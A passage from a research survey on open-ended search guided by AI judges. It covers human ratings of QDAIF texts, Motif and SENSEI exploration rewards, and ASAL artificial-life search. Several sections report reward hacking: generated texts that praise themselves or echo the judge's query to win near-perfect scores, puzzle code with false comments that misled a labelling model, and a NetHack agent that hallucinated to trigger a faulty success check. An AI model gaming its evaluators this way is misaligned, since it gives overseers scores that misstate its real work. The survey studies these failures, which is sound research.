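| QDAIF | Texts from the archive | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.90 |
| Quality-only search | The 100 texts the judge scored highest | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.53 |
| Shuffled prompts | The three seeds, in random order | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.50 |
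| Random search | Any text produced so far | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.30 |

People rated the texts from fixed prompts highest, although that method involves no search. They rated texts from quality-only search, which selects purely on the judge's score, 0.6 points lower. One would expect this if selection favoured texts that the judge overrates.

But the table does not prove it. Texts written from fixed prompts stay close to the hand-written seeds and sometimes copy segments of them, so their high ratings partly reflect the quality of the seeds. Shuffling the same three seeds, still without any search, lowered the average to 3.50, slightly below quality-only search, so the order of the examples alone can account for a difference of this size. Fixed prompts also led QDAIF overall only because of the opinions, since QDAIF scored higher on both kinds of story. Each figure for a single kind of writing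 is based on only five texts, and two annotators typically differed by 0.9 points on the same text.

The study also included a human version of the QD score, which rewards a set for containing good texts in every category that the annotators recognised. QDAIF scored 0.772 out of 1, and fixed prompts 0.767. QDAIF's clear advantage in the judge's figures had almost disappeared, though five texts are a crude test of a method designed to fill 20 cells.

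In a separate experiment on story genre, the judge's scores did not reflect an improvement that people noticed. When the team replaced the 13-billion-parameter writer with versions of 30 and 70 billion parameters, the average human rating rose from 3.43 to 3.60 and then 4.03. The QD score showed no such trend and was lowest for the largest writer.

### The highest scores

Across the whole study, texts with higher model scores received higher human ratings, but this correlation disappeared among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1.

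The individual ratings, which Bradley and colleagues published in full, show that human ratings dropped among the texts the model scored highest. The 45 texts with model scores from 0.98 to 0.994 average about 3.8 from human raters, while the 18 with scores of 0.995 or more average about 2.3. Seventeen of those 18 came from QDAIF and one from quality-only search. None came from fixed prompts, shuffled prompts or random search, which do not select on the judge's quality score. This pattern fits the extremal case of Goodhart's law.

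But the drop was uneven. Ten of the 18 texts came from searches that started without hand-written seeds, and these averaged less than 1.5. The other eight averaged 3.3, not far below the texts in the lower band. Five of those eight came from a single QDAIF run on opinions.

That run shows how much the scores depend on what the judge is asked. The instruction for stories described a good story, but the one for opinions asked only whether the text was closely related to the topic of someone explaining whether they like vegetables. One of the five texts states three times that the writer would rather eat vegetables than meat at a restaurant. The model scored it 0.999, while people, who had been asked to consider repetition, gave it 2.5. The model answered correctly, since the text is entirely on topic, but the instruction rewarded relevance when the team also wanted good writing.

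### Searches without hand-written examples

The strongest evidence of exploitation comes from the searches without seeds, in which the writing model produced the first texts from the introductory line alone and the search built on them. The team tested these searches with both the standard way of making new texts and a more gradual one, which keeps two of the parent's three examples and replaces the other.

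| Way of making new texts | Seeds | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.90 |
| Standard | No | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.23 |
| Gradual | Yes | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.80 |
| Gradual | No | 4.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.80 |

With the standard method, removing the seeds lowered the average human rating from 3.90 to 2.23. The judge's QD scores were similar with and without seeds, so those scores alone would have given little reason to suspect a problem.

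Four of the five genre stories from the standard unseeded run praise a story instead of telling one. One mentions a wealthy politician and a "spook", then says "It has a lot of suspense and is well written." The model scored it 0.998, and both annotators gave it 1 out of 5. The judge's instruction asked for a story with certain qualities, and this text, which only claimed to have them, scored higher than most real stories.

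Another group of texts begins with the title and author of a real spy novel, usually *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* by John le Carré. The instruction listed titles as undesirable, but the judge hardly penalised them. In one run, one such text scored 0.977 at iteration 53, and similar texts scored 0.995 and 0.996 at iterations 501 and 503. All five texts from another unseeded run began with le Carré's title.

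A model trained on web pages will often produce a blurb or a book title when the prompt mentions a spy story, so these tricks could appear without any search. The judge's blind spot then allowed such texts to survive and become examples for later ones. The study has no human ratings of unseeded texts produced without a search, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from poor first drafts and how much from selection. The results also varied by method, and with the gradual method the unseeded opinions received better ratings than the seeded ones.

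Bradley and colleagues suspected reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming when the specification is a reward or a score. They thought some texts may have contained phrasings that lead a language model to rate them highly even though people would disagree. They suggested using several judges or training the judge on human feedback, but tested neither.

### A judge based on similarity

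The team also tried replacing the judge with a text-embedding model, but only for the opinions. They measured a text's quality by its cosine similarity to the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". They placed it between negative and positive based on whether it was closer to a description of a negative opinion piece or a positive one.

The search soon produced texts that resembled the query itself. The text "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." scored 0.923 in one run and 0.929 in another. In the human study, both annotators gave the lowest rating to all seven texts that the embedding model scored above 0.9. The highest-rated text in these runs was "Eating more vegetables and plant-based foods is fantastic." Its average human rating was 4, but the embedding model scored it only 0.738 because it expresses an opinion and so looks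 less like a description of an opinion piece.

| Search on opinions | Human rating, embedding judge | Human rating, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with seeds | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Standard, without seeds | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Gradual, with seeds | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Gradual, without seeds | 2.1 | 4.3 |

People preferred the texts chosen by the language model in all four comparisons, though again each figure is based on five texts. The failure resembles that of the CLIPDraw drawings that spelled out their prompts. When search rewards similarity to a sentence, repeating the sentence scores well. A judge that answers a question is harder to exploit this way, because repeating the question does not answer it. But the texts that praised themselves took nearly the same approach, and they received near-perfect scores.

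### Variety outside the chosen axis

QDAIF looks for variety only along the axes that the user specifies. Bradley and colleagues treated this as a separate limitation because it can harm the results even if the judge makes no mistakes. In one test, they asked for stories that ranged from a heroic spy to a heroic politician. The search filled all 20 cells and reached a QD score of 19.6 out of 20. But many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected the other character, and some left that character out. A writer would normally care about how the two characters interact, but the axis did not measure that.

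The study's highest-rated set of stories, QDAIF's stories with different endings, has a similar weakness. The set averaged 4.8 out of 5. In three of its five stories, a rich politician hires a spy to steal something, the politician's son recognises the spy, and the son calls the police. The spy then is executed, is charged with treason, or escapes. Both annotators gave all three stories full marks. They rated one text at a time, so the repeated plot did not lower the scores. The endings vary as the axis requires, but a reader who wanted three interesting stories would probably be disappointed.

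The team suggested that a language model could propose new axes during the search, using the notions of interestingness that OMNI relies on. As a preliminary step, they tested adding a second axis, which they chose themselves, halfway through the search. This brought the QD score close to that of a search that used both axes from the start.

### Poems and computer programs

The poetry experiment used a grid of five genres and five tones, with cells such as "dark haiku" and "happy ballad". GPT-4 rewrote an existing poem in a different genre and tone, classified the result and rated it from 1 to 10. After 200 iterations, QDAIF had a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250. Rewriting only the original seed poem gave 99, and asking for 200 excellent poems gave 76. But asking directly for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well as a version of QDAIF that received the same guidance.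 Much of the gain therefore came from telling the model which genres and tones to use.

The human study did not include the poems. GPT-4's ratings of the same poem differed by at most one point, so they were consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Some of the published examples cast doubt on their accuracy. A limerick normally has five lines, but one that GPT-4 rated 9 out of 10 has 25. A three-line poem counted as a romantic sonnet and received a 7, although a sonnet has 14 lines. Bradley and colleagues noted that the higher-rated poems in most genres tended to be longer, and without human ratings it is unclear whether they were also better.

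Computer programs allow a better check, because they either pass their tests or fail them. GPT-4 was asked to write programs for a sorting task without using the built-in sorting functions. QDAIF's QD score was only slightly higher than that of repeated requests for a solution, at 47 against 43 out of 90. Of QDAIF's 100 programs, 77 passed their tests, compared with 78 of the others. QDAIF's programs were much more varied, with 53 per cent using something other than bubble sort, a simple standard method, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Neither the pass rates nor the shares using other methods depended on GPT-4's opinion. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) draws the same contrast between code, whose quality a computer can check by running it, and ordinary language, where a model's scores are harder to interpret and "may be susceptible to reward hacking".

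### Later comparisons

The judge model in the human study was weak by current standards. Even after its extra training, it scored only 58 per cent on a test of whether one statement follows from another, where guessing would score about a third. A newer model might well distinguish a story from a review of one. To find out, researchers would have to run a long search with a newer model as the judge and ask people to rate the highest-scoring texts.

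*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports that its search method, QD-LLM, outperformed QDAIF on creative writing, with a QD score of 63.3 against 44.8. QD-LLM also filled 52 per cent of the cells, compared with 37 per cent for QDAIF, and its texts shared fewer phrases with one another. Phrase overlap measures the wording directly. The QD score is weaker evidence of whether readers would prefer the texts, since QDAIF's own lead almost disappeared in the human ratings.

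*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) includes a small human check of a more recent judge, though the paper is about training language models and does not use a quality-diversity search. People and a language model compared the diversity of two models' responses to 18 prompts, and both generally found the new method's responses more diverse. The paper describes the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the 18 published pairs give a correlation coefficient of only about 0.4. The judge and the people therefore agreed much less on how large the difference was for a particular prompt than on which method was more diverse overall. A search like QDAIF depends on finer-grained agreement, because it compares individual texts and keeps the one with the higher score.

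## Exploration rewarded by model preferences: Motif and SENSEI

QDAIF used a model's judgments to select which texts stayed in an archive. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) instead turned a language model's preferences into a reward to train agents to play NetHack, a 1987 video game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and traps. Each game has a newly generated dungeon, so an agent cannot rely on memorising a route.

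Training ran at about 20,000 frames a second, much too fast to query a large language model about each one, so the researchers collected the model's preferences in advance and trained a small network to reproduce them.

### From preferences to a reward

NetHack displays a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues recorded about 10 million screens from agents at different stages of training and put together 500,000 pairs. They then built the reward in three steps:

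1. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, compared the messages in each pair. It summarised what it knew about NetHack, analysed both messages, and chose the first, the second or neither. The prompt told it to favour play that raises the game's score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.
2. A small network learned to give every message a score, with higher scores for messages that Llama 2 preferred.
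3. A new agent played the game by trial and error and received the network's score as its reward. In some experiments the researchers added the game's own reward.

The second step relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn choices between pairs into scores:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here r(a) and r(b) are the network's scores for messages a and b, and P(a ≻ b) is the probability that the judge prefers a. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probabilities to Llama 2's choices. Where Llama 2 chose neither message, training pulls the two scores together. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

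Researchers call this process distillation. It produces a fast network that can score any message, including messages that Llama 2 never compared.

Llama 2 judged good play, which is not quite the same as interestingness, but many of the highest-scoring messages concern discoveries, such as an opened door, a hidden passage or a boulder moved out of the way. A person would welcome an opened door only for what may lie behind it. The network rewards the agent when the door opens, so the agent does not have to work out much later that opening it was useful.

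The judge also made mistakes. In one published comparison, it preferred a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone.", and explained that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although a staircase up leads to shallower levels. The network's top messages include "It's a wall.", and Klissarov and colleagues noticed a bias towards longer messages.

An agent has fewer ways to exploit such errors than QDAIF's writer had, because it can only make the game display messages that the game's programmers wrote, while the writer could produce any text. But the researchers did not update the network while the agent trained, so the score of any overrated message the agent found would have stayed too high.

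### The threshold and the message count

Before passing the scores to the agent, the researchers changed them in two ways:

reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is the number of times message m has appeared in the current game. If a message is worth 1 point on its first appearance, it is worth 1/8 on its second and 1/27 on its third. An agent that triggered that message forever would collect only about 1.2 points in total.

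When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favours messages about armour and weapons, which makes sense for a human player, since experienced players use such items to become stronger. But the agent's actions in this task did not include using them, so it kept pursuing things it could not achieve.

The threshold sets the reward to zero for the lower half of the messages, because the researchers considered small differences there to be mostly noise. This also discards some useful information, since the agent receives zero reward instead of a penalty for messages about kicking a kitten, which rank near the bottom. The threshold mattered much less than the count, and the agent still performed well across a wide range of thresholds.

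In another comparison, the researchers gave every message a score of 1, which removed Llama 2's preferences and left a reward based only on counting messages. This agent was not competitive with Motif and made no meaningful progress on the hardest task.

### Results in NetHack

The main test was the game's own score. Agents trained only on the distilled reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. Giving the game's reward much more weight in the combination lowered performance towards that of agents trained on the score alone.

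Agents trained on the score also hurried down into the dungeon, where each new level brings points but also stronger monsters, while those trained on the distilled reward fought more, gained more experience and survived longer. The game gives the player a pet, which an agent can kill for points. Agents trained on the score did so in 99.4 per cent of games, compared with 33.4 per cent for agents trained on the distilled reward, although the second figure varied widely between runs. In this respect, the distilled reward was closer than the score to what people want.

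That depended on the prompt, however. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting agent killed 150 per cent more monsters than one trained without that instruction. The prompt had not excluded pets, and the new reward also favoured the game's question about whether to attack the player's little dog.

Four other tasks gave the agent a reward only when it reached a certain place. Two of them required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded at these two, and neither did agents that also received a standard novelty bonus called Random Network Distillation (RND). Motif made significant progress on both. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, RND ended up with a higher success rate than Motif.

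In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives in one branch of the dungeon, below the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Motif succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts when it combined both rewards.

### Misalignment by composition

When Klissarov and colleagues watched the successful games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

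1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the yellow mold and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
4. Wait while the hallucination changes the monster's appearance at random, until it looks like the oracle.

The task software checks whether a character next to the agent appears to be the oracle, but not whether the agent is hallucinating, so it marked the task complete and gave the full reward of 50 points.

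This is a clear case of specification gaming, but the agent exploited this hand-written check rather than Llama 2's preferences. The distilled reward gave no bonus for completing the task. It also favoured messages about hitting and killing monsters, so in the third step the agent had to give up some of that reward to get the game's reward.

The distilled reward still helped make the exploit reachable. An agent trained on the game's reward alone did not discover the routine, because it received no reward until it completed the whole sequence. The distilled reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, which the routine requires. Two of the network's highest-scoring messages are questions about whether to eat a corpse, so the distilled reward may have encouraged that step directly. Once an agent had found the hallucinated oracle by chance, the game's reward would have strongly reinforced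 the routine. With the researchers' weights, one success earned 5,000 times as much reward as a message with a score of 1.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to misaligned behaviour together. The name slightly understates the problem with the game's reward, whose success check was faulty from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone looked harmless because they were not capable enough to exploit the fault. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) emphasise this more in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. They give the success rate as 40 per cent and say that a more capable search exposed a loophole that earlier algorithms had missed.

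Capability does not explain everything, because the wording of the prompt also affected which of two successful strategies the agent learned. Klissarov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", mentioned improvement towards the goal, and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained on the new preferences went down the dungeon and found the real oracle, although the faulty check was still there. The two prompts led to no significant difference in performance on the ordinary score task, so a designer could not have used that test to choose the safer prompt.

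The researchers also fixed the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still solved the task, but less often, so the loophole had been an easier way to get the reward but not the only one.

In another case from the collection, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on videos of people playing Minecraft and then rewarded it for crafting items. The agent found a way to get an item into its inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted this as success. Human knowledge had again made an agent more capable, but the hand-written reward function was still faulty.

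In the second case, false comments misled the judging model. ACES fills a MAP-Elites archive with programming puzzles, using one language model to write them and another to label the skills each requires. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments saying that its simple code required advanced skills. The labelling model copied these claims, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. A similar fix would not have helped Motif, where the error was in the game's software.

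### SENSEI's comparisons of images

Motif needs an environment that describes its events in words, and most do not. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the messages with images and asked a vision-language model directly which image was more interesting. The agent had no task during this phase and was meant to explore as a child does in play. The researchers later tested whether what it had learned was useful.

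SENSEI first used an existing exploration method, Plan2Explore, to collect images. GPT-4 then compared 100,000 or 200,000 pairs of them, depending on the environment, at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per comparison. As in Motif, a small network learned to reproduce the preferences, and its output became a reward for interestingness.

The agent also learned a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop after each action. SENSEI's world model predicts the interestingness reward too, so the agent can evaluate situations it has predicted but not encountered.

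The second part of the reward is an uncertainty bonus. Eight small networks predict what will happen next, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions. It is high where the agent has little experience and falls as the predictions converge. This partly protects against the noisy-screen problem, because networks with enough data should all predict the same average outcome, even for a random event.

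SENSEI combines the two parts in a weighted sum:

reward = α × interestingness + β × disagreement

The weights change with how interesting the agent's situation is predicted to be. The agent mainly seeks something interesting when predicted interestingness is low, and outcomes it cannot yet predict once predicted interestingness is high compared with its other recent experience.

| Environment | What counts as highly interesting | Weights elsewhere (α, β) | Weights in highly interesting situations (α, β) |
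|---|---|---|---|
| Robodesk | Top 25% | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |
| KeyRoom | Top 10% | 1, 0.1 | 0.3, 1 |
| KeyChest | Top 10% | 1, 0.05 | 0.25, 1 |

KeyRoom and KeyChest are small dungeons built with MiniHack, a toolkit based on NetHack. In KeyRoom, the agent has to find a key in a large room, unlock a smaller room and reach the exit. In KeyChest, it has to find a key and use it to open a chest in another room, which ends the game. Robodesk simulates a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet.

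In both dungeons, SENSEI picked up keys and completed the tasks more often than Plan2Explore, even though neither method received the task reward. On the desk, it interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND. Plan2Explore mainly stretched the arm, and RND moved it around the middle of the desk and hit the buttons there. The dungeon results are averaged over ten runs, but the desk results over only three.

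The exploration also helped with later learning. An agent that started from SENSEI's world model learned the dungeon tasks faster than one that started from Plan2Explore's model. It also beat DreamerV3 and PPO, which started from scratch. In KeyRoom, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to solve the task consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues put SENSEI's advantage at roughly a hundredfold. That figure apparently leaves out the 500,000 steps of exploration and the 500,000 steps of image collection before it. Including them would bring the advantage closer to twentyfold.

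### Hidden objects and other limits of the judge

GPT-4's comparisons became less reliable when part of the scene was hidden. Robodesk's normal camera shows the scene from above, and the arm often blocks the view. Sancaktar and colleagues moved the camera to the side, which showed the objects better but made it harder to see the lights that the buttons switch on.

They also had GPT-4 compare each pair from a second camera angle and kept only the pairs for which both answers agreed. This left 139,409 of 200,000 pairs, or about 70 per cent. The team used GPT-4 Turbo for one angle and GPT-4o for the other, so not every disagreement was due to hidden objects. But the pairs should have been relatively easy to judge, since the team had used hand-written rules to make sure they contrasted interesting with uninteresting behaviour. The second angle showed the drawer more clearly, and the agent trained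 on the filtered pairs used the drawer more, while the agent trained on one angle interacted more with the ball and blocks.

The agent interacted with objects more often when hand-written rules replaced GPT-4 as the judge of which situations were interesting. The rules looked for situations where, for example, an object was moving or the drawer was open. GPT-4 is therefore a noisier judge than a good set of rules, but people have to write new rules for every environment.

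For the desk, the researchers had also told GPT-4 what to look for, such as a held object, an open drawer or a stack of blocks. To find out how much this mattered, they instead had GPT-4 describe the scene from one image and suggest what would be interesting. The resulting agent interacted with objects about as often as before, so GPT-4 did not need a person to define interestingness, at least on a desk with a few colourful objects.

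GPT-4 sometimes returned a content-violation error for the dungeon images, perhaps because the character's horned helmet looked demonic, so the team made every character look like a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also confused entrance staircases with exits, an error much like Llama 2's, so the team replaced the entrances with plain floor.

The judge can compare only images recorded in the first round of exploration. Plan2Explore's data contained many accidental pushes against the cabinet and one of the blocks, and agents trained on preferences over that data concentrated on the same two objects. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest repeating the comparisons with images from SENSEI's own exploration, which could lead to more complex behaviour with each round. A new round could also correct errors in the judge's preferences that the agent had begun to exploit.

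### Keeping the agent from repeating itself

The distilled rewards in Motif and SENSEI share a weakness. The judge compares single moments without any record of what the agent has already done, so a good moment gets the same score on every visit, and both methods have to handle repetition outside the judge. OMNI's task filter, by contrast, includes the agent's mastered tasks in its prompt.

| | Motif | SENSEI |
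|---|---|---|
| What the model compares | NetHack messages | Images, with an inventory note in the dungeons |
| What makes repetition less attractive | Dividing the reward by the cube of the message count | A bonus for uncertain outcomes and a lower weight on interestingness |
| What the agent does without it | Keeps pursuing items it cannot use | Stays in one interesting situation |

Sancaktar and colleagues tested an agent that received only the interestingness reward. In KeyChest, it often fetched the key and reached the chest, but stayed there instead of opening it. Standing at the chest with the key earned a high reward at every step, and opening the chest would have ended the game. In KeyRoom, the agent often picked up the key but did not search the room well enough to find the door. On the desk, it mostly used the drawer, the buttons and one block.

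GPT-4 judged the scene at the chest reasonably. A person would also find it interesting, because something is about to happen, but the agent could collect the reward indefinitely without letting it happen. The agent exploited the reward design, which turned a judgment about one moment into a reward for every step.

Motif's count prevents this directly, but it works only if a program can recognise when two events are the same. It also treats small variations as different events, so "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." each start with a full reward. The open maze in the novelty search experiment had a similar problem with end positions, although NetHack has far fewer possible messages.

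SENSEI's disagreement bonus works without labels. The agent is still rewarded for staying at the chest, but it gets a larger reward for trying something new there. Changing the weights also mattered. Six versions with fixed weights did no better than SENSEI, and those that weighted interestingness heavily settled on the drawer, the buttons and one block again. The bonus fades as the networks learn, so an agent that had learned everything about its surroundings might eventually return to the most interesting spot and stay there. The experiments lasted at most a million steps, which is too short to rule this out for a search meant to continue indefinitely.

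A bonus can also fade too early. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *What You Think Is What You See*, rewarded a vision-language agent for being wrong about what it would see next. The agent describes the expected result of an action in words, and a small network called a projector translates the model's internal representation of that prediction into the form used for images. The reward depends on its cosine similarity to the image that follows:

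curiosity reward = β × (2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

A perfect prediction gives no reward, so this method needs no count. But the projector learned superficial matches so quickly that the reward almost disappeared while there was still much to explore, a problem Li and colleagues call curiosity drain. To fix this, they reset the projector to random values whenever its error stops changing. The error then jumps, and the agent returns to familiar places to learn finer details. In the training run they plotted, the success rate rose after each reset.

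With the curiosity reward, the agent solved 74 per cent of puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, compared with 61 per cent without it. Reward weights between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, while a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from its task. Because the reward is a prediction error, an unpredictable screen could in principle keep it high.

In another version of their experiment, Li and colleagues tested how far a curiosity reward could replace a language-model judge that rewarded the agent for the quality of its reasoning. The agent's success rate in Sokoban was 79 per cent with the judge but no curiosity reward, 63 per cent with neither, and 67 per cent with curiosity but no judge. Curiosity therefore made up only a quarter of the loss from removing the judge.

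## Artificial life selected by CLIP: ASAL

Artificial life is a field that studies life through simulation. To learn what living things have in common, including forms that never arose on Earth, researchers build small artificial worlds and watch what develops. Choosing a world's rules is hard because thousands of simple parts can interact in ways nobody predicts, so researchers have mostly relied on intuition and trial and error.

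In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave part of this task to CLIP. Their method, Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), runs a simulation, renders it as pictures and scores the pictures by their CLIP embeddings. The team included Kenneth Stanley, the co-inventor of novelty search, and most of its members worked at MIT or at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. They released the preprint in December 2024 and published a journal version in *Artificial Life* in 2025.

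ASAL's search changes the rules of the world, and in some cases its starting state, whereas training in Motif and SENSEI changed an agent's behaviour inside a fixed world.

### Lenia and the other substrates

A substrate is a family of simulations whose parameters the search can vary. The oldest one that Kumar and colleagues used, Life-like cellular automata, generalises John Conway's Game of Life from 1970. In Conway's game, each cell on a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Life-like automata can use other neighbour counts. For each count from zero to eight, a rule specifies whether a dead cell becomes alive and whether a live cell survives. These 18 yes-or-no choices give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules.

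Lenia is a smooth version of the Game of Life, which Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, introduced. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, takes account of a wide area around it, and changes a little at a time. In the simplest version, the update is:

A(t + dt) = A(t) + dt × G(K ∗ A(t))

A is the grid of values, and dt is the size of the time step. K ∗ A is a weighted average of each cell's surroundings, with the weights arranged in a ring. G is the growth function, which *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) gives as:

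G(x) = 2 × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)) − 1

A cell grows at the full rate when its surroundings average exactly μ, and it shrinks when they are much emptier or much more crowded. The parameter σ sets how quickly growth falls as the average moves away from μ. With μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.02, for example, a cell has a growth of +1 at an average of 0.15 and about −0.73 at 0.11 or 0.19. The program then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

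Some settings produce compact patterns that hold together and move across the grid. Chan identified more than 400 species of them in 18 families, many through interactive evolution, in which a person chooses which patterns to breed. They resemble microscopic organisms, and Chan described them as resilient and adaptive. But *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) cites earlier findings that Lenia's moving patterns tend to become unstable and vanish as the time steps shrink towards continuous time.

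Kumar and colleagues used three more substrates:

- Boids simulates flocking. There are 128 bird-like objects moving at a fixed speed, and a small neural network steers each one left or right according to the positions and velocities of 16 neighbours. The search sets the network's weights.
- Particle Life has 5,000 particles of six types. The search sets a table of how strongly each type attracts or repels each of the others, and how close particles can get before they push apart.
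- Neural cellular automata replace the hand-written update rule with a neural network. The search sets its weights, so it can produce a far wider range of behaviour than in Lenia.

### Three objectives

ASAL can search for three things. In the formulas below, s is the similarity between two CLIP embeddings, xₜ is the picture of a simulation at time t, and pₜ is a text prompt for that time.

**Target:** maximise the average over t of s(xₜ, pₜ)

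The search looks for a simulation whose pictures match the text. CLIPDraw has the same objective but optimizes pen strokes instead of a simulation. The researcher writes either one prompt for the final picture or a series of prompts for successive moments, although a later system called ASAL++ lets a second model write them.

**Open-endedness:** minimise the average over t of max s(xₜ, xᵤ), over all earlier times u < t

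For every frame, the program finds the most similar earlier frame of the same simulation and records how similar the two are. A low average means the simulation keeps producing frames unlike any earlier ones.

**Illumination:** minimise the average over i of max s(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all other simulations j ≠ i

Here xᵢ is a picture from simulation i. The search looks for a set of simulations in which each is far from its nearest neighbour.

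The last two formulas closely resemble novelty search, but they use only the nearest neighbour instead of an average over several, and they measure distance with CLIP, which works for any substrate that a program can draw. Kumar and colleagues regard open-endedness as subjective and treat CLIP's embeddings as a stand-in for the human observer.

### The open-endedness score in ten frames

Suppose a simulation produces ten frames. The first has no earlier frame to be compared with, so the score is the average of nine similarities, and lower scores are better. The table gives invented examples in which unrelated images have a similarity of 0 and identical images have a similarity of 1.

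| World | Similarity of frames 2 to 10 to their nearest earlier frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 every time | 1 |
| Alternates between two unrelated images | 0 once, then 1 eight times | 0.89 |
| Loops through three unrelated images | 0 twice, then 1 seven times | 0.78 |
| Keeps growing new structures | 0.8 every time | 0.8 |
| Keeps its structures and only changes colour | 0.8 every time | 0.8 |

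The alternating world shows why the formula compares each frame with all earlier ones. If it compared each frame only with the one before, this world would score 0, the best result in the table, even though it produces nothing new after the second frame.

The loop of three images scores slightly better than the growing world only because the run is so short. Kumar and colleagues compared 32 frames from each simulation. Over 32 frames, the loop would do worse, scoring 0.94, while the growing world would stay at 0.8 as long as it kept producing new structures.

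Adding more frames would not separate the last two worlds. If the recoloured frames differ from one another, by CLIP's measure, as much as the frames with new structures do, both worlds get the same score. A person would probably find the first world much more interesting.

The score has an advantage over pixel-based novelty when a world dissolves into random flicker. Each frame of static differs from the last in about half its pixels, so a pixel-based measure may treat every frame as new. CLIP probably places these frames close together because they look alike, which gives the world a poor score. This is a reasonable answer to the noisy-screen problem, provided that CLIP doesn't respond oddly to particular kinds of noise.

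The formula also measures only novelty, whereas the definition by Hughes and colleagues requires an open-ended system to be learnable as well. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would score very well on ASAL, although seeing more of it would not help anyone predict the next picture. Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding which definition is right. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), which proposes its own definition, argues that the field still lacks a rigorous one.

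### What the searches found

The searches differed greatly in size and in how much they could change.

| Objective | Substrates | What the search could change | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, one prompt | Lenia, Boids, Particle Life | Rule parameters, and in Lenia also the starting pattern | 160,000 simulations per prompt |
| Target, several prompts | Neural cellular automata | Weights of the update network | 1 million steps of gradient descent |
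| Open-endedness | Life-like cellular automata | 18 yes-or-no entries | All 262,144 rules |
| Illumination | Lenia and Boids, with Particle Life in an appendix | As in the first row | About 3.2 million new simulations |

In the search for open-endedness, there were few enough rules to try them all. Kumar and colleagues ran each one from 256 random starting states on a 64 × 64 grid for 2,048 steps. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent. This is encouraging because the formula does not refer to the Game of Life, but a rule picked at random would also have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking that high. The top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rules, so thousands may have scored better than the Game of Life. Kumar and colleagues looked at the best of them and saw nontrivial patterns that neither settle down nor explode, a condition known as the edge of chaos.

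In its public announcement, Sakana AI went further, calling several of the rules "more open-ended" than the Game of Life. It pointed out that people have found spaceships and computers in the Game of Life and invited readers to imagine what the new rules might contain. The score alone cannot support that comparison, because ASAL scored only random starts and the computers depend on starting patterns that people worked out by hand.

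Kumar and colleagues also mapped all the rules using CLIP's embeddings. The highest-scoring rules sit together on a small island of the map, which the team took as a sign of meaningful structure. But the positions and the scores both come from CLIP, so the island mainly shows that rules with similar scores end up in states with similar CLIP embeddings.

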